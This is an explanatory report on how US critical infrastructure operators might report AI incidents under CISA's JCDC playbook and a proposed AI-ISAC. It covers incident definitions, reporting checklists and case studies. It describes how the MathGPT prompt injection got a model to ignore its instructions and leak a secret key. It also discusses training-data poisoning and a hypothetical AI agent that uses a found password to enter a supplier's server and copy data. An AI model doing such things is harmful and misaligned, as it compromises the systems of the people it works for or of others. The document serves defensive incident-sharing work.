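# Sharing information on AI incidents in US critical infrastructure: the JCDC playbook and the proposed AI-ISAC

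## Background: how infrastructure operators share cyber threat information

The companies and public bodies that run US power grids, water systems, hospitals and banks share information about cyberattacks with one another and with the federal government, mostly voluntarily. An operator that finds an intruder on its network can pass on the intruder's IP address, a file the intruder left behind, or the flaw that let the intruder in. Other operators can then search for the same traces or fix the same flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates much of this work for the government.

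Since January 2025, the federal government has been trying to extend cyber threat sharing to artificial intelligence. CISA published a playbook for voluntarily reporting AI cybersecurity incidents, and the White House then proposed a separate center for AI security threats. Both build on the ways operators already share information about hackers and software flaws. But AI can also cause harm when nobody has attacked it, and it is far from clear that the same channels can handle reports of such harm.

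### Critical infrastructure and the AI inside it

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A 2013 presidential directive divided it into sixteen sectors, including energy, water, healthcare and financial services. AI was not its own sector in August 2026, when *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered a report that urged the government to make it one, with CISA as the lead agency. For now, a utility's AI counts as part of the utility's sector, and there is no AI sector to cover the company that trained the model.

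Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. In a water plant, for example, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water, and a small industrial computer compares the reading with a target and opens or closes a valve. Operators often can't take a pumping station offline for an afternoon to install an update, as they could with an office computer, and its equipment may stay in service for decades. An operator that learns of a flaw may therefore have to protect the equipment in other ways for months before it can install a fix, so early warning is valuable.

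Infrastructure operators use AI for fairly routine tasks. Grid operators, for example, use it to forecast load, the demand for electricity. Supply has to match demand at every moment and many power plants need hours to start, so the operator must estimate tomorrow's demand hour by hour. A machine-learning model, which learns patterns from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, predicts the load from the weather forecast, the calendar and recent consumption. If the estimate is much too low, the operator has to find reserve power at short notice or, in a bad case, cut customers off.

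Water utilities can use a similar model for chemical dosing. Treatment plants add a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that filters can catch them. The right dose depends on how cloudy, warm and acidic the incoming water is, and heavy rain changes all three. Staff traditionally test several doses on samples in jars. A model can estimate the dose immediately from sensor readings, then either recommend it to a person or set the pump directly within fixed limits.

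Fault detection is the third common use. A model learns the normal vibration, temperature or current of a turbine or transformer and raises an alarm when readings differ from it. It can fail by missing a real fault or by raising so many false alarms that staff stop checking them.

An operator often buys such a model from a vendor. The operator sees the wrong dose or the missed fault, while the vendor knows what data the model was trained on and what changed in the last update. Neither may be able to explain a failure alone, so they have a reason to share information even when no attacker is involved.

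### Who takes part

Operators supply first-hand evidence, such as logs, suspicious files, and an account of what broke and when. In return, they get warnings about attacks that have already hit someone else. A small water utility with no security staff also gets analysis it could not afford.

Many operators share first with an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a member body that collects and distributes threat information, usually for one sector. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes ISACs as central data-sharing hubs for sectors such as water, finance and healthcare. An ISAC gathers its members' reports, can remove the name of the member that sent one, adds its own analysis and sends the result to everyone else in the sector. Its staff know the sector's equipment, such as dosing pumps, and which suppliers the members have in common.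 Focusing on one sector is also a weakness, because the same AI model may be in use at a bank, a hospital and a utility, and no single sector's ISAC would see all three. The proposed AI-ISAC would work across sectors. In February 2026 it was still "a pre-decisional memo", according to CISA official Nick Andersen.

CISA, which calls itself the national coordinator for critical infrastructure security, works across all the sectors. Since 2021 it has run the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and other governments. JCDC partners send CISA what they know about incidents and vulnerabilities, which lets it learn of attacks on networks that it does not own and mostly cannot inspect. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the agency may respond by notifying victims, sharing detection methods, publishing threat reports or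 working with partners against an attacker's infrastructure.

Among vendors, software suppliers can fix flaws in their own products, and sharing helps them learn of those flaws early. Security companies watch many customers' networks at once, so they often notice an attack campaign before any single victim does, and AI developers know their own models. CISA announced that about 150 AI specialists from government, industry and other countries helped shape the playbook through two tabletop exercises (sessions in which participants talk through an invented emergency) that Microsoft and Scale AI hosted. The announcement carries endorsements from Cisco, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI and Stability AI. All five sell technology or security services, and none runs a power grid or a water plant. Their endorsements in a press release are weak evidence of how much they will disclose after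 an incident.

Operators can also reach CISA through ANCHOR-CI, a framework the agency set up in mid-2026. It has four types of council through which infrastructure owners and operators advise the Department of Homeland Security. Its initial term is two years, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026). CISA's standing in AI policy is less secure than its title of coordinator suggests. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that the task force does not include CISA, and that experts warned the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result.

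### Why competitors would share at all

Attackers reuse their tools. A criminal group that has rented a server and written a convincing fake invoice will try both on many companies, so the second target can block the attack if the first one speaks up quickly. Passing on an internet address costs the first company almost nothing. The IT Nerd (2026), in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, published this argument from Doc McConnell, head of policy at the security company Finite State: firms that pool threat data can learn from attacks on others "rather than waiting to be targeted". (The law in that title is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the 2015 Act, which happens to have the same initials as the agency.)

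Competition between infrastructure operators is also limited. Water utilities in different cities don't compete for customers. Banks compete on interest rates and service, but hardly on the quality of their lists of malicious addresses, and a panic at one bank can spread to others. Electricity companies share a physical grid, so a problem at one can affect its neighbors.

Companies also have reasons not to share. A company that discloses a break-in may face lawsuits, questions from regulators and worried customers. Its lawyers may worry that regular talks with competitors will look like collusion. Each member of a sharing group also has some temptation to use the others' reports without contributing its own.

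Groups such as ISACs deal with this partly through anonymity and partly through familiarity, since people tend to send sensitive material to people they know. A former employee of the Department of Homeland Security and US Cyber Command said the playbook's success also depends on trust, in CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration, but trust is key*. The 2015 Act addresses some of the legal worries by protecting those who share certain cyber threat information. Thirty-five business associations, including groups for banks, energy companies and water utilities, asked Congress in November 2026 to keep that protection for another ten years, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. They argued that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty. The associations have an interest in liability protection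 whether or not it improves security, so their letter is better evidence that companies fear the legal risk than that the law has stopped any particular attack.

A useful report about AI discloses more sensitive information than a report of an internet address, which reveals little about the company that sends it. CISA's checklist for AI reports includes the model's architecture and source, and what the sender knows about the training data. Some of these details may be what a vendor sells, or the vendor's contract may forbid the operator to reveal them.

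### The vocabulary of a report

If a researcher discovers that a remote-access device used by many water utilities accepts an empty password, the researcher has found a *vulnerability*, a weakness in a system that a threat source could exploit or trigger. In standard security usage, a threat source can be a criminal, an accident or a storm.

In *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately, either directly or through CISA, and the two sides agree to publish once a fix is ready. This gives utilities a chance to install the fix at about the time attackers learn of the flaw, rather than weeks later. CISA handles these cases mainly on a platform called VINCE, where the people who report flaws can work with vendors. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a newer system now screens incoming reports for duplicates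 because AI tools have made flaws much easier to find.

The flaw also receives a *CVE identifier*, a public label from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. For example, CVE-2021-44228 identifies a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used in many other programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and set off an emergency response across government and industry.

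Suppose one utility has not installed the repair, and someone logs in with the empty password and copies the utility's files. This is an *incident*, an event that actually or imminently harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. The playbook adapts this idea to AI systems. A flaw can exist for years without causing an incident. Some incidents involve no product flaw, for instance when an employee gives away a password over the phone.

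An intruder leaves traces, and a trace that others can search for is called an *indicator of compromise*. It might be the internet address the intruder connected from, or the hash of a malicious file. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. Another utility can check for the malicious file without receiving a copy, by comparing that hash with the hashes of its own files. A match almost certainly means that it has the same file.

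Before the utility sends the indicator to its ISAC, it marks the message under the *Traffic Light Protocol*, a set of labels for how far a recipient may share information. TLP:RED restricts it to the named recipients, TLP:AMBER to their organizations and clients who need to know, and TLP:GREEN to the wider security community. TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. If the utility chooses GREEN, the ISAC can alert every member but should not post the address on a public website. The labels have no legal force of their own, so how well they work depends largely on how much the members trust one another.

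### Attacks, malfunctions and intrusions by agents

These terms were developed for cases involving human attackers and faulty products. AI in infrastructure can lead to three kinds of event, and only one of them closely resembles those cases.

In an *attack on AI*, a person deliberately manipulates, steals or disables an AI system. Someone might break into a water plant's records and alter past measurements, so that the dosing model learns to add too little coagulant when the vendor next retrains it. The plant can look for the intruder, who may have left an address or a file that other plants can check for.

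An *AI malfunction* is a harmful failure with no attacker. Causes include drift (a slow change in conditions that makes old training data a poor guide), unfamiliar inputs and bad updates. For example, rain after a wildfire might wash ash into the river that feeds the same plant, and the model might set the wrong dose because its training data included no such water. The harm to customers could match that of the attack, but there would be no malicious address to share. Other plants would need to know which model failed, on what kind of water, and how the staff noticed.

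An *agent intrusion* is unauthorized access to someone else's system by an AI agent that no person directed to do it. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, running commands and other software as needed. Suppose an electricity company has an agent compile a list of spare parts. The agent finds a supplier's password in an old document, logs in to the supplier's server and copies the stock database. The supplier sees a network address and a login time, just as it would if a human hacker had broken in. But the electricity company didn't tell the agent to do this, and there may be no hostile person involved.

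In the first hours, those involved may not know which of these they are dealing with. A wrong dose may come from tampered records or from ash, and a strange login may belong to a criminal or to a customer's AI agent. Some cases are mixed. If an outsider plants hidden instructions in a document that steer the agent into the supplier's server, a person has directed the intrusion, but it began as an attack on AI. A channel that accepts only confirmed attacks would therefore receive some reports late and others never.

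The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops technical standards and guidance, has begun to make similar distinctions. It planned its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents around systems that are "both targets and sources of risk". One session covered attacks on AI systems, another covered misuse and malfunction, and a panel discussed who should do what in an incident now that AI agents are in use. Misuse means using a working AI system against someone else, for example to write fraudulent emails. The target faces a familiar kind of cyberattack carried out with better tools, and can already report it through existing channels.

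### Dates to keep in mind

- **14 January 2025:** CISA publishes the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*.
- **July 2025:** The White House releases America's AI Action Plan, which contains the proposal for an AI-ISAC.
- **14 July 2026:** The White House launches Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and their repair. Utilities and banks are among its users, as Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported.
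- **29 September 2026:** President Trump orders federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they wrote "artificial intelligence" or "AI", with no change in the technologies meant, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains, which is why the National Security Agency now has a page for NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* while older documents keep the former term.
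- **11 December 2026:** The 2015 Act expires unless Congress extends it again. Its original expiry date was 30 September 2025.

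## What the playbook counts as an AI incident

The two tabletop exercises behind the playbook took place in Reston, Virginia, in June 2024 and in San Francisco that September. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organizers wanted to learn how companies would respond to a multi-stage AI incident and what information companies and government could usefully share during one. The San Francisco exercise tested a draft of the playbook using an invented incident in financial services.

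Most of the partners named in the playbook, like the companies that endorsed it, sell technology or security. Information technology is one of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, so that sector was well placed to shape the text. No water or power utility is on the list, but some operators did attend the exercises. Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts*, a participant's account, mentions critical infrastructure organizations that were already using AI in their operations. CISA's page also refers to them without giving names, so a utility may well have attended.

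During drafting, CISA called the document the "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" and said the exercises should gather information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents". The published version has "Cybersecurity" in its title, and its definition of an incident is quite conventional.

That definition is not binding. In the alert announcing the playbook, CISA (2025) only urged partners to build it into their incident response and send feedback. An operator can still send CISA a report that fits none of the definitions. But utility staff will probably consult the definitions when deciding whether to report an odd event through this channel, and other parts of government have started to adopt them. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for NIST's May workshop, uses the playbook's wording as its working definition of an attack on AI.

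### The definition, clause by clause

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an "occurrence" that "actually or imminently" jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, another system "enabled and/or created by" it, or information stored on either. The occurrence must do so "without lawful authority".

Most of this comes from federal law. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), section 650 of title 6, defines the terms used in the part of the law that governs CISA. Its definition of "incident" uses nearly the same words about information systems in general, but its second half also covers anything that jeopardizes "an information system" without lawful authority, with no mention of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The playbook's definition is slightly tighter because it ties everything to those three properties.

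The words "actually or imminently" mean that an event can count as an incident before it causes damage. A vendor that finds an intruder in the database where it keeps training records has an incident, even if the intruder hasn't changed anything yet. If anyone on the internet could alter the database but nobody has touched it, the vendor has a vulnerability instead. "Imminently" is not among the twenty-eight terms defined in this section of the Code, so operators have some room for judgment between those two cases.

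Security staff traditionally protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker can breach an AI system's confidentiality by copying the model, or by querying it until its answers reveal what was in the training data. An attacker can disrupt availability by flooding the system with requests until the operator can't get a forecast from it. Integrity in security usually means that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the data or the system, so a model that is exactly as the vendor delivered it can have integrity and still be badly wrong.

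The playbook added the phrase "enabled and/or created by". Under the Code, information systems already include industrial control systems, such as programmable logic controllers, the small computers that open and close valves in a water plant. The legal definition of an incident therefore covered physical machinery before AI was added. The playbook's phrase links that machinery to AI models. If a dosing model sets the target for a pump controller, the controller is a system that the AI enables. An attacker who uses the model to disrupt the controller has caused an AI incident, even if the model itself is undamaged.

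The phrase "created by" may cover more than CISA intended. If a utility's programmer used a coding model to write the billing software, then read literally, the phrase would make any later break-in to that software an AI cybersecurity incident, even if AI had nothing to do with the break-in.

### "Without lawful authority"

For AI malfunctions, the most important words in the playbook's definition are "without lawful authority". Most clearly, they exclude interference by people who are allowed to interfere with a system. Police who seize a server under a warrant and an engineer who shuts it down for maintenance both make it unavailable, but neither has caused an incident.

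It is less clear whether the phrase covers an event that no person caused. On a narrow reading, it implies that somebody did something they had no right to do, because only people and organizations can have or lack authority. A utility has the right to run its forecasting model, even on days when the forecast is wrong, so a wrong forecast would not count as an incident. On a broad reading, the phrase excludes only authorized acts. A lightning strike that knocks out a data center has no lawful authority behind it, so it would count, and a model that fails by itself might count too.

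The Code gives the broad reading some support. The word "occurrence" does not imply an attacker, and Congress used different language where it had one in mind. For instance, a "cybersecurity threat" is an action that may result in "an unauthorized effort" to harm a system, which implies that someone is making the effort. The Code also describes a supply chain compromise as an incident that an adversary "can leverage, or does leverage", which suggests that an incident can exist before any adversary has used it.

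Still, the narrow reading is probably the better guide to how people will use the playbook. In their workshop slides, Raunak and Cihon put the playbook's definition under "AI Under Attack", a category they describe as adversarial, and put malfunctions in a separate category with its own definition. The slides are decent evidence of how informed readers in government understand the text, though they are not a legal interpretation and NIST didn't write the playbook. The playbook's exclusion of safety risks also supports the narrow reading. An agent intrusion fits the definition's wording more easily than a malfunction does, because the agent enters a system without its owner's permission.

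### A wider definition of vulnerability

The playbook uses NIST's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that could be "exploited or triggered by a threat source". Exploiting a weakness requires a person with a purpose, but triggering one may not, depending on what counts as a threat source.

NIST's glossary of security terms includes in its entry for *threat source* a "situation and method that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability". The entry cites several NIST publications for this wording, including the catalog of security controls from which the playbook takes its definition of vulnerability. NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* lists the types of threat source as hostile attacks, human errors, failures of an organization's own hardware or software, and disasters and accidents beyond its control. In the guide's example, the same event, a server going offline, could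 result from a deliberate flood of traffic, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure.

Accidents and equipment failures therefore count as threat sources, and the playbook's definition of a vulnerability is broader than its definition of an incident. A weakness that only an accident could trigger is still a vulnerability, but if the accident happens, the result is not an incident on the narrow reading.

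NIST's vocabulary plainly covers accidents, but an operator has to stretch it to count drift as a vulnerability. The guide does mention "emergent vulnerabilities", which arise over time as an organization's surroundings change and its existing controls become inadequate. This sounds a lot like drift, though NIST was writing about security controls, not the accuracy of a statistical model. The guide also defines a threat as something that does harm through unauthorized access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service. An accident can easily do one of these, as when a technician deletes the wrong file. A model that slowly becomes less accurate does none of them, at least until somebody has to switch it off.

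The definition in federal law is even narrower. The U.S. Code defines a "security vulnerability" as an attribute that could help someone defeat a security control, which is meant to stop unauthorized efforts to harm a system. A dosing model that misjudges water full of wildfire ash does not defeat a security control. An operator might reasonably call this problem a vulnerability in the playbook's sense but find that the legal term doesn't cover it, which could affect the legal protection for sharing information about it.

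### Leaving out safety

According to a disclaimer, the playbook does not cover AI safety, meaning risks to life, health, property or the environment. Organizations are to handle such risks under their own procedures.

The playbook is best read as covering attacks, whatever harm they do, but not dangers that arise without an attack. A literal reading would be odd in a document meant for critical infrastructure, because an attacker who corrupts a dosing model endangers people's health, and CISA surely wants to hear about it. In that case, a water utility would report the intruder to CISA and deal with the unsafe water under its own emergency plan.

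There are good reasons for such a limit. CISA is a cybersecurity agency, and the response work described in the Code consists of tasks such as giving technical help to victims of cyber incidents and warning others who may have the same weakness. Its analysts can trace an intruder through a network, but they could add little about the chemistry of coagulants. A channel open to every AI failure could also fill up with reports that a security team can't use. Raunak and Cihon's examples of malfunction range from operational failures in infrastructure to chatbots that encourage their users' delusions.

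Much critical infrastructure also already has safety regulators. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency and the states oversee drinking water, and the Food and Drug Administration oversees medical devices. If CISA asked for reports on the same failures, operators would have one more agency to deal with during an emergency.

But in a water plant or on the grid, physical harm is most of what people worry about. The integrity of a dosing model matters to people outside the utility mainly because a wrong dose could cause harm. Other parts of the law cover physical harm too. The Code describes a lead federal agency for each sector, which works with the Department of Homeland Security in an "all hazards environment", so a cyberattack is one hazard among several. Section 677a, which PolicyRisk's *Definitions* reproduces, defines a "significant incident" partly by harm to public health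 and safety. But an event must first count as an incident, so a malfunction that made a whole town ill would not necessarily qualify.

Existing regulators also help less than they seem to. A water regulator may learn that a plant exceeded a limit on cloudiness without learning which model set the chemical dose or which other plants use that model. An organization's own procedures are worse in this respect, because they may work well at the plant where the model failed but do nothing for other plants that bought the same product.

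CISA's choice not to run a safety channel seems reasonable. Leaving each organization to manage alone is harder to defend, because the playbook could have referred organizations to their sector's lead agency. That would have given them somewhere to send the information and kept the playbook just as focused.

### A poisoned model and a drifting one

Suppose an electricity company's load forecasts are repeatedly too low on hot evenings in July. One possible cause is poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The attacker might have broken into the company's records in March and lowered the recorded demand during past heat waves by a few percent. When the vendor retrained the model on those records in May, the model would have learned to underestimate demand on hot evenings.

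The playbook counts this as an incident because the intruder acted "without lawful authority" and the records, and later the model, lost their "integrity." The incident began in March, well before the first bad forecast, because the altered records already put the model in imminent danger. It would still be an incident if the culprit were an employee with a valid password, since permission to open the records doesn't include permission to falsify them.

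The other possibility is drift. Over three years, thousands of households bought air conditioners and electric cars, but the model still predicts evening demand from the older patterns it learned. The same wording excludes this event. The company had full authority to run the model. Nobody broke in or altered the model or its records, so their integrity is intact in the security sense. The model still answers every request, and no information has leaked. To call this an incident, the company would need both the broad reading of "without lawful authority" and the everyday meaning of "integrity".

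The company could try to report a vulnerability instead. NIST's definition includes weaknesses in "internal controls", and the company evidently had nobody comparing its forecasts with actual demand. The change in its customers' habits would then be the situation that triggered the weakness. This reading is debatable, because drift fits NIST's terms awkwardly in general, but the words "triggered by a threat source" do not rule it out.

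The safety disclaimer might not apply to the drifting model. If the company covers each shortfall with expensive reserve power, it loses money but endangers nobody's life or health. The drift would then be neither a cybersecurity incident nor, on most readings, a safety matter, even though every other utility with the same model may be making the same mistake.

In July, operators in the control room see the same low forecasts either way. An engineer might find the cause by comparing the training records with an old backup. If the records differ and nobody can explain the change, the company has an incident to report to CISA. If they match, the cause is more likely drift, and the playbook gives the company little reason to tell anyone.

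## How a report moves from an operator to CISA and out again

Suppose the engineer's comparison turns up a difference. Somebody lowered the recorded demand in March, and the vendor trained the load-forecasting model on the false figures. The electricity company decides to tell CISA and can do so in three ways, which differ in who reads the report first and how easily CISA can find the AI details later.

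### Choosing a channel

The simplest way to report an incident is to email JCDC. Partners can fill in the playbook's checklist and send it to the team, and companies outside the partnership can write to JCDC too. CISA accepts incomplete checklists and asks partners to share "early and often", because the root cause of a security problem in an AI system can be hard to identify. The electricity company could therefore write in the first week, before it knows how the intruder got in.

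CISA also has a voluntary incident portal, a web form that encrypts submissions and accepts reports of every kind of cyber incident. The form has no separate fields for AI, so the company would have to describe the model, its version and the date of its last retraining in free-text boxes. CISA therefore can't readily search old reports for the same model unless someone has labeled them. Partners who use the portal should also email a JCDC representative, presumably so that the AI group hears about the report.

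New vulnerabilities go on a separate form for coordinated disclosure. The electricity company would use it if the intruder got in through an unknown flaw in its database software. CISA also wants unpublished proofs of concept on this form. A proof of concept is a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, so an unpublished one would be especially dangerous to send in an ordinary email. Proofs of concept that are already public can go in the checklist.

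The electricity company may therefore need to file two reports about one break-in: an incident report on the altered records and a vulnerability report on the database. Mentioning each report in the other would help, because different people may handle them.

An operator could also send the report through its ISAC, since the checklist covers whether the sender obtained the information directly or through another organization. That would keep the operator's name out of the report, but CISA would have to send any questions through the ISAC, and it is likely to have many about an AI incident.

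### Conditions on the report

The playbook's first checklist covers what the sender wants from CISA and what CISA may do with the information. The sender first states what feedback it wants. The electricity company might ask whether anyone else has seen the intruder's internet address, or whether other customers of the same vendor have found altered records. The second question is more valuable because the company cannot answer it alone.

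The company then chooses a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) marking. If it marks the whole report TLP:RED, the people it names at CISA can study the report but can't use it to warn other utilities. If it marks everything TLP:GREEN, a description of its forecasting system could reach the wider security community. The company can avoid both problems by sending two messages, one with the intruder's addresses and file hashes marked TLP:GREEN and another with the details of the model marked TLP:AMBER.

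In this checklist, "attribution" refers to whether CISA may name the company as its source, while in the second checklist it refers to the attacker's identity. A security company may like to be named in a government advisory, but an electricity company probably doesn't want its customers to read that somebody tampered with its forecasts.

The last condition is which of CISA's partners may see the report. This overlaps with the Traffic Light Protocol, but a written condition can be more specific than a color. For example, the sender could allow CISA to tell other utilities but ask it to wait before telling the vendor's competitors.

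### The nine rows

The second checklist covers the event itself. CISA also prints it at the end of the fact sheet as a tear sheet, a few pages that an operator can keep with its emergency plans.

| Row | What the sender describes | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Incident, attempted attack, suspicious activity or vulnerability; where the information came from; how confident the sender is | CISA can route the report and decide how far to trust it |
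| First detection | How the intruder got in; internet addresses, file hashes and times; what the attacker used each address for | Other operators can search their own logs |
| System and network vulnerabilities | Known flaws that attackers are exploiting; serious flaws with no sign of exploitation yet; public proofs of concept | Operators can decide which repairs to make first |
| Affected AI artifacts and systems | Model name, version, task, architecture and source; developer; agentic or third-party platforms; software libraries | Others can check whether they run the same model or component |
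| Affected users or victims | Sector, location and number of users; type and severity of harm; outside systems the model could reach | CISA can work out whom to warn |
| Broader impacts | Spread to other machines, stolen data, effects on business, suppliers and other sectors | CISA can judge how urgent the case is |
| Mitigations | What the sender has done, such as restoring an earlier model | Other victims can copy a fix |
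| Attribution and malicious actor | Who the attacker may be, with a level of confidence; techniques and tools | Analysts can link separate attacks |
| Technical data and analysis | How the attacker used its techniques; malicious prompts and the model's responses; overlap with older malware | Specialists can reproduce and study the attack |

Most of these rows would fit a report on an ordinary cyber intrusion. The last row, for example, covers files in the recycle bin and unusual changes to the registry, the database where Windows stores its settings. Only the fourth row is mainly about AI, though several others include an item or two that an older checklist would not have had.

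The model's version is probably the most useful of the AI details. If the vendor retrained the electricity company's model on false records in May, a utility that still runs the April version may be unaffected. The model's architecture, or general design, is useful because an attack developed against one model sometimes works on others of similar design, so a utility with another vendor's product might still want to test it. The checklist also includes the model's "lifecycle phase", for instance whether the attack happened during training or after the model went into service. In the forecasting case, other customers would know from the phase to examine their old training records as well as current network traffic.

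The line about agentic and copilot platforms covers, in effect, what the model could do besides produce text or numbers. A related item in the row on victims is for listing outside systems the model may have had direct access to. Both help establish how far the damage could have gone. A forecasting model that only displays a number can mislead an operator, but if an attacker takes control of an agent that can log in to the billing system, the company has to check that system too.

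For language models, the checklist includes the adversarial prompt, which is the text an attacker used to make the model misbehave, and the model's response. The prompt is the nearest equivalent of a malware sample, but it is less dependable evidence. A malicious file has the same hash on every computer, whereas a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and the prompt may stop working after an update. An attacker can also reword a prompt in seconds. The prompt is therefore more useful as a test case for people who run similar systems than as something to block.

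The row on the attacker is for techniques from two catalogs maintained by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer networks in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. If two companies describe the same technique in different words, a shared catalog lets CISA see that they match. An operator reporting an AI malfunction would have to leave this row blank, since there is no attacker.

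The checklist has surprisingly little on training data. One line begins with "the training dataset" but then lists facts about the model, such as its name and its task. The only other direct reference is "data provenance", listed among the supply chain impacts. In a poisoning case, analysts would want to know which records somebody changed, over what dates, by how much, and who had permission to edit them. The electricity company could put all this in the report, and CISA would presumably welcome it, but someone filling in the checklist line by line wouldn't think to include it.

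### A worked example: MathGPT

The playbook demonstrates the checklist with a real case from January 2023. MathGPT was a small public web application that answered math questions using GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Such models were bad at exact arithmetic but fairly good at writing programs, so the application had GPT-3 turn each question into a short Python program. The application then ran the program on its own server and displayed the result.

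A user realized that this arrangement would run almost any program he could get GPT-3 to write. He used *prompt injection*, which means giving a language model text that overrides the developer's instructions. Instead of a math question, he typed requests to ignore the earlier instructions and write a different program. After several attempts, he got the server to display its environment variables, which are values that programs on the server can read. They included the secret key the application used to pay for GPT-3. Another prompt produced a program that never finished, and the application stopped responding. He told the developers, who filtered out some prompts and replaced the key.

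Much of this fits the checklist. The entry point was the public question box. The affected model was GPT-3, and the application that ran its code was just as important. The technique has an entry in ATLAS. Someone who stole the key could have run up the owner's bill or used up the application's quota, and the endless program shows that an outsider could also take the service down. The new key and the prompt filter belong in the mitigations row.

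For some entries, the example has the answer "Unknown/Not Willing to Share". This helpfully shows that CISA accepts reports with gaps, because a company that thought it had to complete every line might never send one. But the answer combines two different situations. If the sender doesn't know which version of a model it was running, CISA might get the answer from the vendor. If the sender knows but its contract forbids sharing the information, CISA might offer a stricter marking or talk to the sender's lawyers. With two separate answers, the analyst would know which of these to try, and the sender would need no more effort to respond.

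Another company could do a lot with the MathGPT report, even with some gaps in it. For example, engineers at a water utility whose assistant turns staff questions into database queries could test it with similar prompts. They could also run the generated code in an isolated environment that holds no passwords, stop any program that runs longer than a few seconds, and put a spending limit on the assistant's API key. Filtering known prompts would help less, because the next attacker will phrase the request differently. The attacker's internet address, which operators usually look for first in a report, would be almost no use here.

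The example is less informative about infrastructure because MathGPT controlled no equipment, and its developers could change the key and continue operating it. An operator with a suspect dosing model would also have to describe what the model is connected to, what limits the pump controller enforces and whether staff can run the plant by hand. The checklist has room for these facts under configuration and impact, but the example doesn't show how much detail would be useful.

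### What CISA does with the report

Once a report arrives, CISA combines it with the information it already has and checks it. Staff remove victims' identities and harmless indicators. A company that copies every address from its logs into a report may include its own backup server or a large cloud service. If CISA passed that list on and other utilities blocked every address on it, they could cut themselves off from a service they depend on.

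A detailed AI report may identify the victim even with the company's name removed. If only three electricity companies in a region use a certain vendor's model, a warning that gives the model, the region and the month of the attack leaves few candidates. CISA can remove more details, such as the model's version number, but the other two companies need that information.

An AI report is also harder to check than a malware report. An analyst can run a suspicious file in a safe environment and watch what it does. To confirm that someone poisoned the load-forecasting model, the analyst would need the training records, an older copy for comparison, and preferably the model itself, and the vendor holds some of these. In the fact sheet, CISA says it aggregates, validates, analyzes, anonymizes and enriches what partners send, and it describes no separate procedure for AI. CISA would probably have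 to rely on the company and the vendor to do much of the testing.

Analysts then enrich the report by adding information from other sources. They might find that the address in the electricity company's logs also appeared in an attack on a bank, or that the intruder's methods resemble those of a known group. This is the main thing CISA can offer that the company couldn't get from a consultant, though a large security company with thousands of customers can do some of it.

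Finally, CISA decides on defensive action within the limits of the sender's Traffic Light Protocol marking. The fact sheet sets no deadline for any of these steps, so an operator can't count on an answer in time to affect tonight's forecast.

### When several organizations have to act

The playbook has a process called *enhanced coordination* for threats that a single warning won't deal with. CISA and its partners may then take several defensive actions at once. The playbook's example is an attack on users of PyTorch, a free software library that many developers use to build AI models.

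Installing PyTorch also installs other packages it needs, called dependencies. In December 2022, one of these was torchtriton, which PyTorch's maintainers kept in their own collection. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index, the main public collection of Python software, and the installation program gave the public version priority. From 25 to 30 December, people who used that program to install PyTorch's nightly build for Linux, an experimental version that changes every day, could get the attacker's package. It collected information such as passwords and login keys from their computers and sent it to a server the attacker controlled.

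No single organization could deal with all of this. The maintainers of PyTorch could rename the dependency and tell users to uninstall the affected version. The public index could remove the malicious package. Security companies could look for its hash on their customers' machines, and internet companies could block the address that received the stolen data. But none had a complete list of victims, because anyone can install free software without registering. A body such as CISA could have helped by getting the same instructions to many sectors at once and warning organizations whose computers were contacting the attacker's server.

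The case suits CISA because almost nothing about it depended on AI. The attacker didn't alter a model or its training data, and the same trick works on any software that installs dependencies this way. The malicious package left a hash and a network address that defenders could search for with tools they already had. Coordination over the poisoned forecasting model would be slower because the vendor would have to work out which customers' models were trained on altered records, and some customers might have no old backup for comparison.

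### Sharing before there is an incident

The playbook also asks partners to share information during routine operations, including trends they have noticed, assessments and drafts of upcoming reports. Its example of proactive sharing involves Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software to police forces.

Clearview kept its source code on a password-protected server, but in 2020 an outside security researcher found that anyone could register an account and log in. The server held copies of the company's applications, keys to its cloud storage and a token for its internal messages. The cloud storage contained about 70,000 videos. An attacker with the same access might have copied the software or tampered with its data, which could have led the system to misidentify people.

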